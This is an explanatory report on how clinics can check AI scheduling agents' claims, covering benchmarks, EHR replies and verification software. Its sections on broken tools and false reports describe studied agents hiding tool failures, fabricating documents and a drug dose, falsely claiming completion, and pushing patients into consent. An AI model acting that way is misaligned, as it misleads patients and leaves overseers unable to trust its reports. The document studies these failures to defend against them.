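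Over 144 matched pairs, the evidence reduced wrong final claims by 40, or 28 percentage points. The reduction was 23 in 48 pairs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 17 in 48 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported cautiously enough to avoid these errors without the evidence. Such caution prevents false confirmations, but a patient who hears that the agent isn't sure still doesn't know whether she has an appointment.

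The check helped more when only some parts of a task had succeeded, as in a half-finished move. In those cases, it cut the rate of wrong claims by 52 percentage points, or 14 fewer wrong claims in 27 pairs.

Wang also analyzes lost replies. Suppose the EHR saves a booking but its reply never arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. It would see the same timeout if the EHR had saved nothing. Call the two histories *h* and *h′*, write O for what the agent can observe, and write S for the set of next steps that are safe. The agent is stuck when

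O(*h*) = O(*h′*) and S(*h*) ∩ S(*h′*) = ∅

The agent sees the same thing whether or not the first booking went through, so no next step is safe in both cases. Booking again creates a duplicate if the first booking went through, and moving on leaves the patient without an appointment if it didn't. A more capable model could guess better, but it could not be sure.

One protection is to give the agent a query that shows which of the possible histories actually happened. Another is to attach an identifier to each request, so that the receiving system recognizes a repeat and doesn't carry it out twice. Interfaces with this second protection cut the rate of duplicates by 57 percentage points over 72 pairs. Wang caused all of these faults deliberately, so the results show what each protection does when a fault occurs, not how often faults occur in practice.

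### Letting software decide when the task is finished

In Wang's tests, the agent still wrote the final claim. Many agent products go further and let the model's output decide when the work stops. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) compared this with rules that let the surrounding software decide. Under each rule, they ran eight models through 12 two-step tasks six times each, for a total of 576 runs. A program checked the state of the simulated system to determine whether each run had succeeded.

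| What decides whether to continue | Tasks completed | Runs that stalled |
|---|---|---|
| A status tag that the agent writes | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| Whether the agent sent a tool call | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| Software that reads the task's state | 40.8% | 59.0% |
| The same software, with permission to use default values | 81.1% | 18.6% |

A run stalled when the agent waited for a user who had nothing to add. Under the status-tag rule, another 22.7% of runs ended because the agent left out the tag, and 1.6% ended because it wrote "completed" too early. Neither failure can happen when software reads the state, because nothing the agent says can end the run.

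The software could detect an unfinished task, but it reached 81.1% only when its prompt let the agent fill in missing details with default values. The simulated user gave the same permission under the first two rules, so 81.1% is the fairer figure to compare with their results. The software condition also prompted the agent to continue in a different way, so the rule alone may not explain the whole gain. A clinic wouldn't want an agent to pick a default doctor or date, so its software should pass the call to staff when it finds that a booking is incomplete.

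Wang, Wang and Wu also removed the tool an agent needed for the last step and told the agent that another system would handle that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, though the task was equally unfinished in both cases. These reports may have referred only to the agent's own part of the task, but a patient would take them to mean that the appointment was booked. The same situation exists at any clinic where the agent collects preferences and staff make the booking.

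Researchers repeated the question in 820 cases where an agent had wrongly reported completion, and the agent answered "completed" again every time. In a separate set of cases, where the agent had left out its status, a direct question got the right answer 98% of the time. Repeating the question gave the agent no new evidence, so asking "are you sure the appointment is booked?" is a poor substitute for querying the schedule.

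Newer models may err in the opposite direction. On tau2-bench's telecom tasks, GPT-5.5 usually gave the wrong status in the middle of a task. GPT-6 Astra was right every time at that stage, once the researchers ignored a formatting error, but it recognized only 48% of finished tasks as finished. A scheduling agent that doesn't recognize a finished booking might book the same visit twice.

### Agents with broken tools

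*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents conceal failure. It gave 11 models 200 tasks that involved reading or downloading files, but made the tasks impossible by disabling the tools or leaving out the files. An honest agent would say that it couldn't do what the user had asked. An LLM judge decided from the final answer and the files whether the agent had disclosed the problem.

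When the file-reading tool was broken, agents did not disclose this in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the requested file was unreadable but a similar one was in the same folder, agents used the similar file without saying so in 53.6% of cases. When the user asked for a document that did not exist online, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases.

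This differs from misreading, as the logs from one medical task show. The agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner and logged "Dose found: None." It then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. A second search would not have helped, because the first had already returned the right result.

The instructions were part of the cause. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Clinics often want an agent to file a structured summary after each call. If the form's only outcomes are "booked," "moved" and "canceled," the agent has no way to record a failure.

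Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, but the same three models still left between 25% and 50% of failures undisclosed. In a later version of the paper, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a tool solely for reporting failure. Undisclosed failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 90% to 67.5% when the file opened normally and lacked the needed information. The tool seems to work best when the agent receives a plain error message.

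All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer ones disclose missing tools more often. Results for one model can vary greatly with the type of failure. GPT-5 never hid that a document didn't exist, but when a download tool was missing, it hid this in 72.5% of cases.

### Looking for false reports inside the model

A model's internal activity might show that something is wrong even when its final report can't be trusted. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small open models, using Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks and similar tasks that could be completed. Of the 3,210 runs they collected, 940 ended in a false report of completion. They treat these as mismatches between report and log, and argue that a mismatch doesn't prove the model intended to deceive.

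As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers at each of its layers. Xu and colleagues recorded these numbers at the start of the task, over the last few steps, and just before the final report. They trained a probe, a simple statistical formula that uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the report will be false. The probe's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best LLM judges.

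The probe may be detecting that a task is going badly rather than that the report is false. All the false reports came from impossible tasks, while many of the truthful ones came from tasks that went well. A probe that detected only whether a task was going badly would therefore score well above chance.

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to trigger a self-audit. When the estimated risk passed 50%, the software prompted the agent to review its log, look for failed tools, and disclose any substitute source. Under a neutral prompt, false reports fell from 73.6% to 16.4% for one model and from 57.9% to 19.3% for another. The audit worked far better than repeating a question, probably because it directed the agent to specific evidence. The tasks remained impossible, and about one report in six was still false.

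Few clinics could use this method because it needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell closed models generally don't give customers. Like Advani's word-counting classifier, it also estimates something a clinic can look up.

### Why ordinary software should run the check

The remedies in these experiments work on different causes:

| Cause | What the log shows | What helps |
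|---|---|---|
| No check | No query after the last write | Software that queries the schedule after every change |
| Evidence misread | A result that contradicts the report | A fixed comparison by a program, or a fresh reviewer |
| Failure concealed | An error or empty result that the agent registered | A way to record failure, and a confirmation that the agent can't issue alone |

When the agent runs the check itself, the check is one more tool call and can fail like any other. The agent can skip it, or receive "no appointments found" and announce a booking anyway. An instruction such as "always verify before confirming" makes these errors less likely, but the agent may not follow it.

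An ordinary program can run a full read-back after every write, whatever the agent has said. If the saved entry matches the request, the program releases a confirmation built from that entry. If not, it blocks the confirmation and alerts staff. This deals with all three causes, because the confirmation no longer depends on whether the agent checks the entry, reads it correctly or reports it honestly. The program must also control what the patient hears. If the agent can still say "you're all set" before the comparison finishes, the patient may hang up with a false confirmation.

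The program also needs the correct expected result. The login test had one success condition, which the tester wrote before any run. In a clinic, the condition changes with every call, so before the agent writes to the schedule, the software should store the details the patient has confirmed. If the agent could supply or edit those details afterward, it could change them to match whatever it had booked.

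The comparison also has to come after the agent's last write. The web agent was logged in after its third step, so a check then would have passed, but its fourth step undid the work. Once the software has sent the confirmation, it should either block further changes or run the comparison again after each one.

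## What success rates count in ThinkingBox and CareConnect

A program that compares saved records with requests can also test an agent before a clinic buys it. Over enough test tasks, the share that end with the right records is the agent's success rate. But some published success rates measure something else, such as whether the agent sent the expected commands. ThinkingBox, which Microsoft released in August 2026, checks the records an agent leaves behind. In July, researchers at the American University of Beirut described CareConnect, an appointment agent whose developers scored it on its commands and replies.

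### A hotel booking with an empty field

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveler who asks a support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent takes the booking reference, looks up the reservation and says it has added the request. But the booking's field for special requests is still empty, and the traveler finds out at check-in.

ThinkingBox tests for this much as tau2-bench does, with a simulated customer and a program that checks the final records. In this task, the booking starts with no special requests and a support ticket is open. The simulated traveler reveals the booking reference and a preference for a room away from elevators and ice machines only if the agent asks. To pass, the agent must add the quiet-room request to the booking and mark the ticket "solved" with the correct resolution. The software collects the records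 through a channel hidden from the agent, then shuts down that copy of the system, so the next run starts from the original records.

In this test, an LLM judge checks only whether the agent told the traveler that the hotel can't guarantee the room. An agent can say that in many ways, so matching exact words wouldn't work. A run passes only if the judge finds that the agent said this and the records are also correct.

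Most of the tests ignore the order of the agent's tool calls. An agent might read the ticket before the booking, skip an unnecessary lookup or retry after a temporary error, and still do the job. Microsoft argues that a test requiring one exact sequence would wrongly fail such an agent.

The result also depends on how much of the database the program compares. One version of the quiet-room test uses a hash, a short code computed from the database's contents that changes if any of the contents change. Another version checks only the fields that should have changed, so it would pass an agent that added the request but also canceled another guest's room.

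Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, guard against such side effects by copying every table before and after the run and computing the differences:

added = after \ before

removed = before \ after

The backslash means entries in the first set that are not in the second. A third set holds entries that exist in both copies but have changed. If a patient moves her visit from Tuesday to Thursday, the Thursday visit should be the only new entry and the Tuesday visit the only removed one. If the EHR keeps canceled visits and changes their status, the Tuesday visit belongs in the third set instead. Apart from a few fields that the test ignores, such as time stamps, any other difference reduces the score to zero, even if the agent did everything the user asked. Pysklo and colleagues used this method on 224 office tasks, including 60 in a replica of Google Calendar. A clinic could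 use it on a test copy of its schedule.

### 65% on one try, 25% on all twenty

ThinkingBox comes with 507 tasks at five fictional organizations: a retailer, a car insurer, a travel company, an online bank and a consulting firm. None of the tasks involves health care. Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task, for about 122,000 runs in all.

GPT-5.4 did best, succeeding in 65.4% of its tries. It passed 128 tasks (25%) on all 20 tries and failed 45 on all 20. It passed the other 334 on only some tries, and the published figures imply a success rate of about 61% on these tasks.

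If every task had the same 65.4% chance of success on each try, almost none would have passed 20 times in a row (0.654²⁰ ≈ 0.0002). So the average combines some tasks that the agent did reliably with a much larger group where the result varied between tries.

A patient usually makes her request once, so her chance of success is the single-try rate, not the 25% of tasks that GPT-5.4 got right every time. The 25% matters to the manager who decides which kinds of request to give the agent, because a clinic receives the same kinds hundreds of times. If the manager tried each of the 507 tasks once with GPT-5.4 and approved the ones that worked, about 331 would pass. Only 128 of those passed every time in Microsoft's tests, so the manager would have approved about 200 tasks that the agent sometimes gets wrong.

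Twenty successes in a row are limited evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that fails a task 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 straight tries.

Pass^20, the share of tasks that pass on all 20 tries, can be confused with pass@20, the share that pass at least once. GPT-5.4's pass^20 was 25%, but its pass@20 was 91%. A clinic can't get the 91% by letting the agent keep trying, because ThinkingBox restores the original records before each attempt. In a live schedule, someone has to notice that the first attempt failed, and the next attempt starts with any duplicate visit or wrong cancellation the failed one left behind.

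Models with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both succeeded in about 38% of runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed 14% of the tasks every time, compared with 3% for Kimi-K2.6. Kimi-K2.6 passed more tasks at least once. A clinic that planned to use its agent only for tasks it completes reliably would do better with Claude Opus 4.6.

Success rates also varied widely by type of business. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 70% of retail runs but only 22% of car-insurance runs, so a clinic can't assume that a success rate from another industry, or perhaps even another medical specialty, will apply to its own calls.

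Newer models have replaced several of these. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, four months before Microsoft published its results, and has since released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has also replaced Claude Opus 4.6. Current models would probably score higher, but they would still need repeated tests. If an agent succeeded in 99% of runs, as many as a fifth of the tasks could still fail at least once in 20 tries.

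### What went wrong in the failed runs

Microsoft assigned each failed run to one main category. The shares below are averages.

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs | An equivalent in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returned an error or a search found nothing, and the agent didn't recover | 77.5% | The EHR rejects the slot, and the agent doesn't find another |
| The agent made a change, but the wrong one | 12.1% | The agent books the wrong doctor |
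| The agent's reply was incomplete, contradictory or premature | 7.9% | The agent leaves out the preparation instructions |
| The agent looked things up but never tried to make the change | 2.5% | The agent finds an open slot and never books it |

The categories describe where each run went wrong, not what the agent told the user. Microsoft doesn't report how many failed runs ended with a claim of success, so these figures can't be compared with Advani's false-success rates.

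In the largest category, the tool's response usually contains a sign of a problem, so software can hold back the confirmation, but catching a wrong change requires a full read-back.

### How CareConnect reached 91.8%

*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested CareConnect on 680 scripted scenarios. The agent runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and has eight tools, including ones to find, book, move and cancel appointments. Its test database contained 30 invented patients and 60 invented clinicians. CareConnect completed 624 scenarios, or 91.8%.

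A scenario counted as complete if the agent made the expected sequence of tool calls, gave them accurate parameters (such as the right slot) and ended with an appropriate reply. Hasan and colleagues describe automated checks of the tool calls, the replies and the safety rules. They do not describe reading the resulting appointment from the database.

The agent got 179 of its 3,462 tool calls wrong, but the paper reports that no error damaged the data, because validation caught every mistake before it reached the database. Validation can reject a badly formatted date or a slot that doesn't exist, but it would probably accept an open slot on the wrong day. Eleven of the 56 failed scenarios involved ambiguous dates, such as "next Friday" said on a Thursday. If the agent chose the wrong Friday and a slot was open, the booking command would have been valid. Reading the saved appointments would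 have shown whether this happened.

The 91.8% shows that CareConnect usually chose the right commands and replies in scripted conversations. The share of appointments that were correct could be higher, because an agent that made the right booking by an unexpected route would fail, or lower, because an agent that sent the right command would pass even if the database never saved the change. Unsaved changes were probably rare in this test, because the database was a small file within the same system. They may be more common in a hospital, where the EHR is a separate system. Hasan and colleagues list hospital integration among the steps still needed before real use.

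The 91.8% also includes many scenarios that had nothing to do with changing an appointment. In 280 of them, the agent had to do things like answer a question about parking, recognize an emergency or refuse to give medical advice, and it passed 94.3%. It passed 90.0% of the other 400, but some of those also had no appointment to book, because they tested whether the agent could handle a full schedule. The group for moving and canceling appointments had the lowest rate, at 88.5%. Hasan and colleagues report no repeated runs, so nobody can tell how many of the 624 successes would happen again.

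CareConnect compares its agent with an 85% success rate for human receptionists, which it estimates from companies' web pages. The source it cites describes a "scheduling rate," which is probably the share of calls that end with an appointment. If so, a receptionist lowers the rate by correctly telling a caller that there are no openings. The comparison doesn't show that CareConnect books more accurately than people do.

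CareConnect also sends the patient's confirmation email, using another of its eight tools. The same agent tells the patient "you're all set" and sends the email, though she may take these as two separate confirmations. If the agent misunderstood the date, the email could repeat the mistake. Hasan and colleagues describe no rule requiring the email to match the saved appointment.

### Three tests of health-care work

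Three other benchmarks check saved records in simulated health-care systems, though none focuses on booking appointments. *HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office work such as requesting an insurer's approval for treatment. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) uses cases in which primary-care doctors had consulted specialists. *χ-Bench*, also written CHI-Bench (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), covers insurance approvals and phone calls offering patients extra support.

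| Benchmark | Tasks | What a pass requires | Best single-try rate | Best rate on all three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthAdminBench | 135 | Every subtask is correct; programs check 1,177 of the 1,698 subtasks and an LLM judge checks 521 | 36.3% | Not reported |
| PhysicianBench | 100 | Every checkpoint is correct; programs look for the agent's orders in a FHIR server, and LLM judges assess reasoning and notes | 46.3% | 28.0% |
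| χ-Bench | 75 | Both a program that checks the saved records and an LLM judge approve | 28.0% | 18.7% |

These rates don't predict how often an agent would get an appointment right. The tasks are much longer than booking an appointment, averaging 27 tool calls in PhysicianBench, and many need medical judgment. Newer models have also replaced the ones with the best scores. But some of the failures could easily happen in scheduling too.

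GPT-5.4 completed 82.8% of HealthAdminBench's subtasks but only about 27% of the whole tasks, because a single error fails a task and the average task has more than 12 subtasks. Booking has fewer steps, but an agent that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors, still gets all five right only 77% of the time. A vendor's accuracy per step will therefore look better than its accuracy per appointment.

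Agents often failed at the final step of a task. In HealthAdminBench, GPT-5.4 found the required information 96% of the time but correctly carried out final actions, such as submitting a form, only 66% of the time. In χ-Bench, 23.3% of the 5,886 failures occurred because the agent never took a required final action.

Liu and colleagues found something close to a false confirmation when they compared the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. When these agents failed to carry out an action, they had usually described the right action in a clinical note but never created the order in the EHR. A doctor reading the note could reasonably think the test or prescription was on its way.

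The software around the model also had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 36.3% of HealthAdminBench's tasks with Anthropic's own software for operating a computer, but only about 15% with the researchers' simpler software. A vendor therefore can't support claims about its scheduling agent by citing the underlying model's score with someone else's software.

### When the record is right but the agent broke a rule

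In some χ-Bench tasks, the agent phones a patient to offer a support program and must get consent before asking health questions. In 337 failed runs, the patient refused at first and the agent kept changing and expanding the offer until the patient said yes. A consent field in the record would look the same whether the patient agreed freely or gave in, so the scorer has to examine the conversation to tell the difference.

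Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a result like this a "corrupt success", meaning that the final state is correct but the agent broke a rule or misinformed the user on the way. In a clinic, an agent might move the right appointment to the right time without checking who was calling. The schedule would look the same as if the agent had checked, but that agent might later let a stranger cancel a patient's surgery.

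Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They combined the benchmark's score with six further checks:

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

U is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success and 0 if it doesn't. Each I is 1 if the agent passed one of the checks and 0 if it failed. The checks cover whether the agent:

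- followed the company's rules;
- described those rules correctly;
- did what it said it had done;
- reported data accurately;
- respected the customer's wishes;
- answered the customer's questions.

A single 0 makes the whole score 0.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task. Excluding those successes lowered GPT-5's success rate on airline tasks from 60% to 44% and Mistral-Large-3's from 40% to 9%. The best rate for passing a task on all four tries fell from 58% to 24%.

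In one case, Kimi-K2-Thinking rebooked a customer on the correct flights and received full marks on the benchmark. But it had told the customer that one flight left at 5 PM, when the airline's system listed 11 PM. A patient who is told the wrong time may miss her appointment even if it was booked correctly. Testers therefore need to compare the saved appointment with both what the patient asked for and what the agent told her.

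Cao and colleagues do not include skipped identity checks among the failures they report. In a worked example, they do ask whether the agent authenticated the customer before opening the booking. In the experiment, all three models scored perfectly on a narrower check that the account they discussed belonged to the authenticated customer. A clinic would need its own test with callers who give a wrong date of birth or ask about someone else's appointment.

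The 27–78% range covers violations that vary widely in seriousness. An agent that transfers a customer without answering a question fails just as completely as one that makes up a price. GPT-5 judged most of the checks, including those on its own runs. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline cases it had flagged and confirmed about 95% of them, but that review couldn't show how many violations GPT-5 had missed. All three models are now old.

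Cao and colleagues also found errors in the benchmark's expected results. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the rules didn't allow the agent to cancel. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking, which the rules allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulated conversation ended before the agent could book. The run counted as a success because the database hadn't changed. If the agent had made the booking the customer wanted, the run would have failed. Anyone who writes tests for a scheduling agent has to consider every acceptable outcome, especially when the patient's first request is impossible.

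A test can require particular steps without prescribing the whole sequence, so these findings need not contradict Microsoft's advice to ignore the order of tool calls. A clinic could let the agent look up slots in any order and still require it to verify the caller before opening a record and get a clear yes before changing one. Ordinary software can check both requirements from the time-stamped log.

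### Questions to ask about a vendor's success rate

1. **What did the scorer check?** The strongest answer is a full read-back of every appointment by software separate from the agent. Matching tool calls are weaker evidence, and a judge's opinion of the transcript is weaker still.

2. **Which calls did the vendor leave out?** Suppose an agent takes 1,000 scheduling calls, transfers 300 to staff and completes 650 of the rest correctly. The vendor could report 65% of all calls or 93% of the calls the agent kept. Both are accurate, but only the first tells the clinic how much work will remain for staff. Questions about parking or opening hours should have a separate rate.

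3. **Is the rate per step, per call or per appointment?** Moving a visit should count as one success only if the new booking and the cancellation both worked and nothing else changed.

4. **How many times did the agent try each task, and how many tasks passed every time?** The answer should be broken down by type of request, so that the clinic can withhold the unreliable types. A vendor that reports only pass@k is counting tasks that may have failed on most tries.

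5. **What did patients hear when the agent failed?** The vendor should count false confirmations separately from transfers to staff.

6. **Did the test include required steps and refusals?** It should include callers who fail the identity check, patients who change their minds, and requests that the agent has to turn down.

7. **Which version did the vendor test, and when?** The answer should name the model, the surrounding software and the EHR. A change to any of them is a reason to repeat the test.

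8. **Can the clinic run the test itself?** The best arrangement is a test copy of the clinic's own EHR, with its visit types and booking rules but invented patients. If the vendor charges for each booking, the clinic should also be able to check the bookings on the invoice against its live schedule.

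## What Epic's and Oracle Health's replies prove about a booking

A clinic that tests an agent on a copy of its EHR has to know how that EHR responds to a command. Epic and Oracle Health, two of the largest American EHRs, respond differently. Epic's FHIR booking command returns the saved appointment, while Oracle Health's returns an empty body, with the new record's address and version number in the headers. With either system, the patient can end up with the wrong appointment, two appointments or none, even when the reply looks like success.

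### Moving a visit in Epic

Varma, in *Epic Appointment Booking, Cancellation, and Rescheduling*, a guide for developers, describes how software moves a visit. To move a patient from Tuesday at 10:00 to Thursday at 2:30, the integration software:

1. finds her record, retrieves her upcoming appointments and saves the identifier of the Tuesday visit;
2. checks whether the hospital lets patients change that visit without speaking to staff;
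3. reads the visit type and asks Epic for open slots of that type;
4. sends back the slot she chose exactly as Epic supplied it, because Epic rejects altered slot data.

AWS lists GetFutureAppointments, GetOpenSlots and ScheduleAppointment as the Epic commands for retrieving visits, finding slots and booking.

The Tuesday visit still has to come off the schedule. Neither AWS's list nor Epic's public FHIR catalog has a separate rescheduling command, but a single write may be enough. An earlier version of Varma's guide describes an extra field in ScheduleAppointment, OriginalAppointmentDAT, that holds Epic's internal time stamp for the old visit. According to that version, a booking with this field cancels the old visit and creates the new one "atomically," meaning both changes happen or neither does. The current version has dropped this claim. It describes a reschedule as a booking that refers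 to the original visit and uses whatever command the hospital has enabled, and it tells developers to confirm in testing that Epic releases the original.

Cisco's software for connecting AI agents to Epic reschedules a visit with two writes. Webex Connect's *EPIC Reschedule Appointment Flow Template* books the new visit, checks Epic's reply for an appointment identifier, and then sends a separate command to cancel the old visit. If the cancellation fails, the software retries it up to a set limit and then stops. The template has no step that removes the new booking, so the patient would have both visits if every retry fails.

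It is harder to tell what Amazon's agent does. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Connect Health* includes a RescheduleAppointment action, but this belongs to Amazon's own software. The list doesn't show whether the action triggers one Epic command with the extra field or two commands in a row.

A clinic can check what rescheduling does by moving a visit in its test copy of Epic and looking up both the old and the new entry. AWS says the test environment has all the features of the live one. Until the test passes, the clinic can turn off rescheduling in Amazon's settings, which AWS says sends those requests to staff.

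What the patient is left with after a failure depends on the order of the writes:

| How the software moves the visit | If the first write fails | If the second write fails |
|---|---|---|
| One command does both | Old visit only | There is no second write |
| It books, then cancels | Old visit only, if the software stops there | Both visits |
| It cancels, then books | Old visit only, if the software stops there | No visit |

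Argonaut's *Patient based Scheduling Use Cases*, part of a guide to scheduling with FHIR, lists canceling the old visit before booking the new one. While the guide was in development, Brandon-larue-zocdoc raised the main weakness of this order in *scheduling / Issue #29* (2018), asking what should happen if the booking fails after the software has canceled the old visit. Healthedata1 replied with a suggestion to require software to verify the cancellation before rebooking. Argonaut's *Argo-Scheduling Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0* still lists that advice as something to add. Verifying the cancellation would prevent a patient from having two visits, but she could still end up with none if the booking then failed.

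Booking the new time before cancelling the old one is usually safer, because staff can remove an extra visit more easily than they can recover a slot that someone else has taken. It can cause trouble when the two times overlap, such as a move from 10:00 to 10:15. *Appointments Management*, a standard for the software that English family doctors use, requires a warning when a patient already has an appointment at an overlapping time. The agent needs a rule for handling that warning.

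### What Epic returns

Epic's FHIR booking command, $book, returns the booked appointment, so software can compare its details with the request. But *Scheduling* describes Epic's FHIR scheduling services as prototypes, and Amazon's agent books through Epic's private ScheduleAppointment command instead.

Every reply also has a numeric status code from HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic. The code 200 means "OK," but Varma warns that Epic can return 200 with an error in the body of the reply. The guide's earlier version gives an example where the body contains the error code SLOT_TAKEN and a message that the slot is no longer available. Software that checks only the status code would count this as a booking. Varma also mentions that stray spaces in an identifier can make a cancellation fail without a clear error.

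### An empty reply from Oracle Health

Oracle's *Create an appointment* includes a sample booking. The request has the status "booked," a reference to a patient, a reference to a slot, and the reason for the visit ("I have a cramp"). The slot reference is a string of numbers that stands for a particular clinician, place and time. Oracle's reply contains the following:

| Part of the reply | Value in the example | What it shows |
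|---|---|---|
| Content-Length | 0 | The body is empty |
| Location | Appointment/20465903 | The address of the new record |
| ETag | W/"0" | The record's version |
| Last-Modified | 19:49:23 | When the record last changed |
| Date | 19:49:25 | The time of the reply |
| X-Request-Id | A long identifier | Which request to ask Oracle about if something goes wrong |

This is good evidence that Oracle created a record. But neither the request nor the reply contains the date of the visit or the name of the clinician, so neither would show whether the software picked the wrong slot from the list.

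Oracle's reply doesn't show whether the patient has an appointment. Software can also send Oracle a request with the status "proposed," which gives a range of acceptable dates, about a year in Oracle's example, instead of a slot. The reply to this request has the same form as the reply to a booking, with an empty body and a new record address. Software that treats every new address as a booking would tell a patient that she has an appointment when she has only asked for one.

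Oracle may also ignore any field it doesn't support. For example, its list of supported fields doesn't include one for an interpreter. If a clinic's software sent that field, Oracle might save the visit without it and return the same empty reply.

Some FHIR systems can send more. *Create Interaction*, from England's National Health Service (NHS), lets software choose between an empty body, the saved record, and a report on how the operation went. Oracle's instructions for creating an appointment list no such option, so the software has to send a separate query to see the saved record. Even where the option exists, software should compare the returned record with the request. NHS Digital warns that the two can differ because the receiving system may merge the request with existing content, apply its own rules or not support some of the values.

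Moving an appointment is simpler with Oracle's interface than with Cisco's two-step method for Epic. Oracle's *Patch an appointment* describes a single command that replaces the slot in the existing record. If the command fails, the patient should still have her old visit. A successful reply again has an empty body, so the software still has to look up the new time.

### The version check

To change an Oracle appointment, software must send an If-Match header with the version number it last read. Suppose the agent reads the Tuesday visit at version 3. While the patient considers moving it to Thursday, a receptionist moves the visit to Wednesday, and the record becomes version 4. The agent's command still has version 3, so Oracle rejects it with error 409 (Conflict). If the software leaves out the version number, Oracle returns error 412 (Precondition Failed).

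A 412 means the software has a bug, because it should always send a version number. After a 409, the software should read the appointment again, and the agent should tell the patient what has changed. If the software only fetched the new version number and resent the command, it would overwrite the receptionist's change.

Developers can easily confuse 409 and 412, because HTTP's general rules use 412 for a version that doesn't match. NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API* gives both codes the same meanings as Oracle does. Oracle also uses 409 when software tries to add video links to a visit that already has them. Code 423 means that someone is currently changing the record, and 424 means that the change depends on another operation that failed.

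The version check protects only existing appointments. A new booking has no earlier version to compare against, so the check can't stop the software from creating the same visit twice.

### "Received" and "processed" in older messages

Many hospital systems still exchange appointments through HL7 version 2, a message format that predates FHIR and is maintained by the same organization, HL7. In version 2, a receiving system can send two acknowledgements for one message. CA, for "commit accept," means the receiving system has stored the message safely. AA, for "application accept," means the application has processed it. AE reports an error, and AR reports a rejection.

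If an agent's software treats CA as success, it may confirm an appointment that the EHR later rejects. AA is better evidence, but the operator has to know which system sent it. Some hospitals route messages through an interface engine, software that passes them between systems. Depending on its settings, the engine may return AA as soon as it has queued the message.

Even an AA from the EHR may refer to the wrong kind of record. Epic's *Scheduling* describes one version 2 interface that receives appointments at outside organizations. Staff can't check patients in to these appointments, cancel them, or access them from the clinical schedule. If an agent sent a booking there by mistake, the interface could process it without error and the patient would still not have a visit at the clinic. Epic has another interface for appointments that staff can act on, and a third that answers queries about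 scheduled visits.

### "Pending" is not "booked"

Every FHIR appointment has a status. HL7's *ValueSet appointmentstatus* defines eleven, including these five:

| Status | Meaning | What the agent can tell the patient |
|---|---|---|
| proposed | Nobody has finally accepted the request, and it may not have a time yet | "I've sent your request" |
| pending | At least one participant hasn't finally accepted | "The clinic still has to confirm this" |
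| waitlist | The patient is waiting for an opening, with or without a provisional time | "You're on the waiting list" |
| booked | The visit will go ahead at the stated time | "You're booked," followed by the saved details |
| cancelled | The appointment is canceled | "That appointment is canceled" |

A hold is easy to mistake for a booking because the EHR's replies can look alike. In Argonaut's guide, software can ask the EHR to hold a slot while the patient gives more details. The EHR returns code 200 and an appointment record with the status "pending." When the software then books the slot, the EHR again returns 200 and an appointment record, this time with the status "booked." Software that checks only for a 200 and a record would treat the hold as a booking, and the patient would unknowingly lose the slot when the hold expired.

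A "cancelled" entry in a patient's record may have been only a hold, not a booked visit, because software following Argonaut's guide releases a hold by changing its status to "cancelled."

Products also use different words for these statuses. Canvas Medical, an EHR company, uses "attempted" for "pending" and "confirmed" for "booked." But in Webex Connect's *Confirm Appointment Flow Template*, confirming means recording that the patient plans to attend an existing appointment. So an operator should check what "confirmed" means in its own system before letting the agent use the word.

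### How bookings go wrong

Another caller can take a slot between the search and the booking. This is harmless if the software reads the error and the agent offers another time. If the EHR supports holds, holding the slot prevents most of these collisions.

A timeout doesn't show whether the EHR saved the booking, so an automatic retry can create a duplicate. This can happen even when the EHR rejects the retry. Suppose the first attempt did book Thursday at 2:30. The retry fails because the patient's own appointment already fills the slot. The agent then offers 3:15 and books that as well.

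Retrying a cancellation is less dangerous but can still mislead the patient. Webex Connect's *Cancel Appointment Flow Template* retries after a timeout. If the first attempt worked, the second may return an error because the visit is already canceled. The agent could then tell the patient that the cancellation failed, and the patient might turn up for a visit that no longer exists.

FHIR offers some protection against duplicates through the conditional create, in which software sends a search along with the new record. If the search finds a matching record, the system doesn't create another. Oracle's *Conditional Create* describes this option for a different Oracle product, but Oracle Health's booking instructions don't list it, and Varma's guide doesn't mention it for Epic. Firely, which makes FHIR software, also warns that two conditional creates may both succeed even when one matches the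 other.

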